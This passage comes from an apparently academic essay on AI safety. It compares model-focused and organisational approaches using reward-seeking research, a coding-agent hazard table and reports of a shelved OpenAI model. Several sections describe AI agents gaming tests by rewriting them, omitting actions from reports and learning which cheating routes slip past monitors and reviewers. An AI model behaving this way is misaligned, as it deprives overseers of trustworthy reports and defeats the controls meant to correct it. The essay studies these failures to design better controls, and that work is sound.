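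Actual training methods are more complicated, but *Trait Hitchhiking* found the same pattern in a simulation. A trait became more common when it was correlated with the quality that earned reward, even though the trait was not part of the reward formula. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread, which suggests that developers should look for bad traits early, while they are still rare.

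*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking will become more common than narrower habits. A trick that helps with only one kind of task isn't reinforced by training on others, whereas thinking about the grader can help with all of them. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it starts out very rare, if the training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, and an uncomfortable one, because developers usually vary the training to make a model more capable.

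People choose the graders, the tasks and the deadlines, so a model's habits also have organisational causes. This supports the systems view and fits Bijker's idea of the ensemble well. But researchers had to experiment on the model to find the difference between 87 and 9 per cent, which they could not have found by interviewing managers.

### Can a component defeat its controls?

Both sides accept that models have faults and that organisations should catch them. They disagree about whether a capable enough model would undermine the organisation meant to contain its faults.

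Suppose there are 200 ways for a coding agent to pass its tests without doing the work. A monitoring program misses 20 of them, a human reviewer also misses 20, and only two get past both. If the agent picks a way at random, it escapes notice 1 per cent of the time. If it has learned which ways go unnoticed, it can use one of those two every time. The controls are the same in both cases, so an engineer who multiplied their miss rates would estimate 1 per cent for both agents, which is far too low for the second.

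Organisations already deal with people who look for gaps in their controls. A bank assumes that some employee will try to steal, so it requires two signatures on large payments. Similarly, a firm can keep its backups where the agent has no access and record the agent's actions in a log the agent can't edit. Controls like these don't depend on the agent's honesty, so people who take the systems view are right to prefer them.

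Many controls depend on the model itself. STAMP relies on feedback, and a firm that uses agents heavily may get most of its feedback from them. An agent may write the code, test it and summarise the results for a manager who doesn't have time to check them. As the firm hands over more of this work, it has fewer independent controls.

Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, partly because they share Ahmed and colleagues' worry about a closed research community. They also think that talk of future inventions distracts from harms in existing systems. That may be a fair criticism of some forecasts, but Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in models that already exist. A systems analyst should want that result because it shows which feedback not to trust.

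### The hazards of one coding agent

Suppose a firm that sells concert tickets uses a coding agent to maintain its booking program. The agent edits the program, runs tests and releases new versions once an employee approves them. In the table, a hazard counts as fixable by a better model if a realistic improvement in the model would nearly remove it without any change in how the firm works. It counts as fixable by better organisation if the firm could nearly remove it with the same model. Some hazards need both kinds of change.

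| Hazard | What it yields to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads clear instructions | Better model | The firm has little left to clarify |
| The agent agrees with an employee's wrong explanation of a bug | Better model | Developers can measure this habit and train against it |
| The agent has a password for card details that it doesn't need | Better organisation | The firm can withdraw the password |
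| Nobody has checked that the backups work | Better organisation | The firm can give someone the task |
| Two agents make changes that are correct separately but conflict | Better organisation | Someone has to be in charge of how the programs fit together |
| The agent rewrites a test so that faulty code passes | Both | Training makes this rarer, and locked tests stop the most obvious cases |
| The agent leaves some of its actions out of its report | Both | The model should report honestly, and someone should compare the report with a separate log |
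| The employee approves changes without reading them | Both | The firm has to allow enough time, and the agent has to write changes a person can follow |

There is good evidence that training can reduce hazards like the first two. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on, to longer conversations and to larger models.

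Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure well. A reward-seeking model might also improve on every measure it could recognise as a test. The test in longer conversations makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a model may recognise those conversations as tests too.

Some of the marks are open to dispute, and a more capable model would change others. A very good agent might notice the untested backups and warn the firm. But the warning would help only if someone acted on it, and Silicon Valley Bank responded to a warning by changing its risk model.

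### Why safety researchers seldom study people

The last row of the table depends on how closely employees read an agent's work after months of finding nothing wrong. Model benchmarks cannot measure this, so somebody has to watch employees at work. Yet AI safety research rarely involves human participants. To find out why, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical research, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions.

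People in all four groups agreed that research with human participants is valuable. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many people also reported tensions with their mentors or institutions. They disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value this research less and worked with other disciplines less often, and Bo and colleagues link this partly to unfamiliarity with the methods.

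Several of the technical researchers interviewed complained that their own field reduces harm to one arbitrary number. *Measuring the Machine* gives an example of how fragile such numbers can be. In 2022 LaMDA, a Google language model, gave divergent answers to nearly the same question about family, depending on whether the question used the word "important" or "unimportant".

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and about 70 per cent of the people they surveyed worked in universities. Those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in research on people. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles these researchers face than of opinion inside AI companies.

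Research on explainable AI shows the harm this neglect can do. Engineers built tools that explain a model's advice, assuming the explanations would help people make better decisions. When researchers finally tested the tools on people, they found that explanations can make users rely on a model too much. A company that adds explanations to its coding agent could similarly lead employees to approve more changes without reading them.

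### A shelved model and evaluators inside laboratories

Companies already mix the two approaches. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and meant it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

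*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions. Headlines such as *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) referred to deception. The two results are more specific than that word and more useful to a systems analyst, because a firm needs limits on what an agent may do and feedback on what it has done. Astra was worse in both respects, and customers would have been supervising it less.

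Kroll and colleagues ask what use a safety test is if a company's leaders release a product that fails it. OpenAI's tests measured the model, and they mattered because the company acted on the results and cancelled the release. One decision doesn't show that OpenAI always behaves this way, and outsiders can't tell how many earlier models it released with similar results. Comparing each model with its predecessor also has the same weakness as NASA's reviews, because each small decline in a long series could pass.

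In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access to the company similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of embedded evaluations with OpenAI. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can test that component, but one who works inside the company can also find out whether engineers had time to run the tests and what happened to the people who reported bad results.

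Kroll and colleagues warn that an official critic achieves little without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. METR's staff should have much better information than outsiders, and some protection because Anthropic doesn't employ them. Their influence is harder to judge, because being able to publish a critical report is different from being able to stop a release. At NASA, outside regulators learned only of problems that engineers had already flagged, a limitation that embedded evaluators could at least avoid.

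### What would change each side's mind

An experiment could test the crux directly. Redwood Research has trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this version follows the grader far more than the original does. On one set of tasks, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original. Researchers could give each model to several teams of programmers, some with weak controls and some with strong ones, and count the harmful changes each team released. The table shows two possible results for every 1,000 changes.

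| | Weak controls | Strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 2 |
| Reward-seeking model, first possible result | 60 | 6 |
| Reward-seeking model, second possible result | 60 | 50 |

In the first result, strong controls remove nine-tenths of the harm whichever model a team uses. People who think safety belongs mainly to the model would have to accept that good organisation can contain a model with a bad disposition, at least at this level of ability. In the second, the same controls remove nine-tenths of the harm from the original model but only a sixth of the harm from the reward-seeker. Kroll and colleagues would have to accept that a model's disposition can decide whether an organisation's controls work.

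Records of real incidents would also help, if companies logged them as METR has proposed. Investigators could check whether the model in each incident had behaved as its developers specified. If it usually had, engineers should spend more of their time on how the system's parts fit together. If models had often hidden their actions from competent supervisors, more of the funding should go to studying models' dispositions.

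Neither kind of evidence would settle the matter for long. Apollo Research explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it now prioritises research on how training shapes a model's behaviour over evaluations, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Organisations also change. A firm that did well in the experiment might dismiss half its reviewers a year later because the agent had made so few mistakes.
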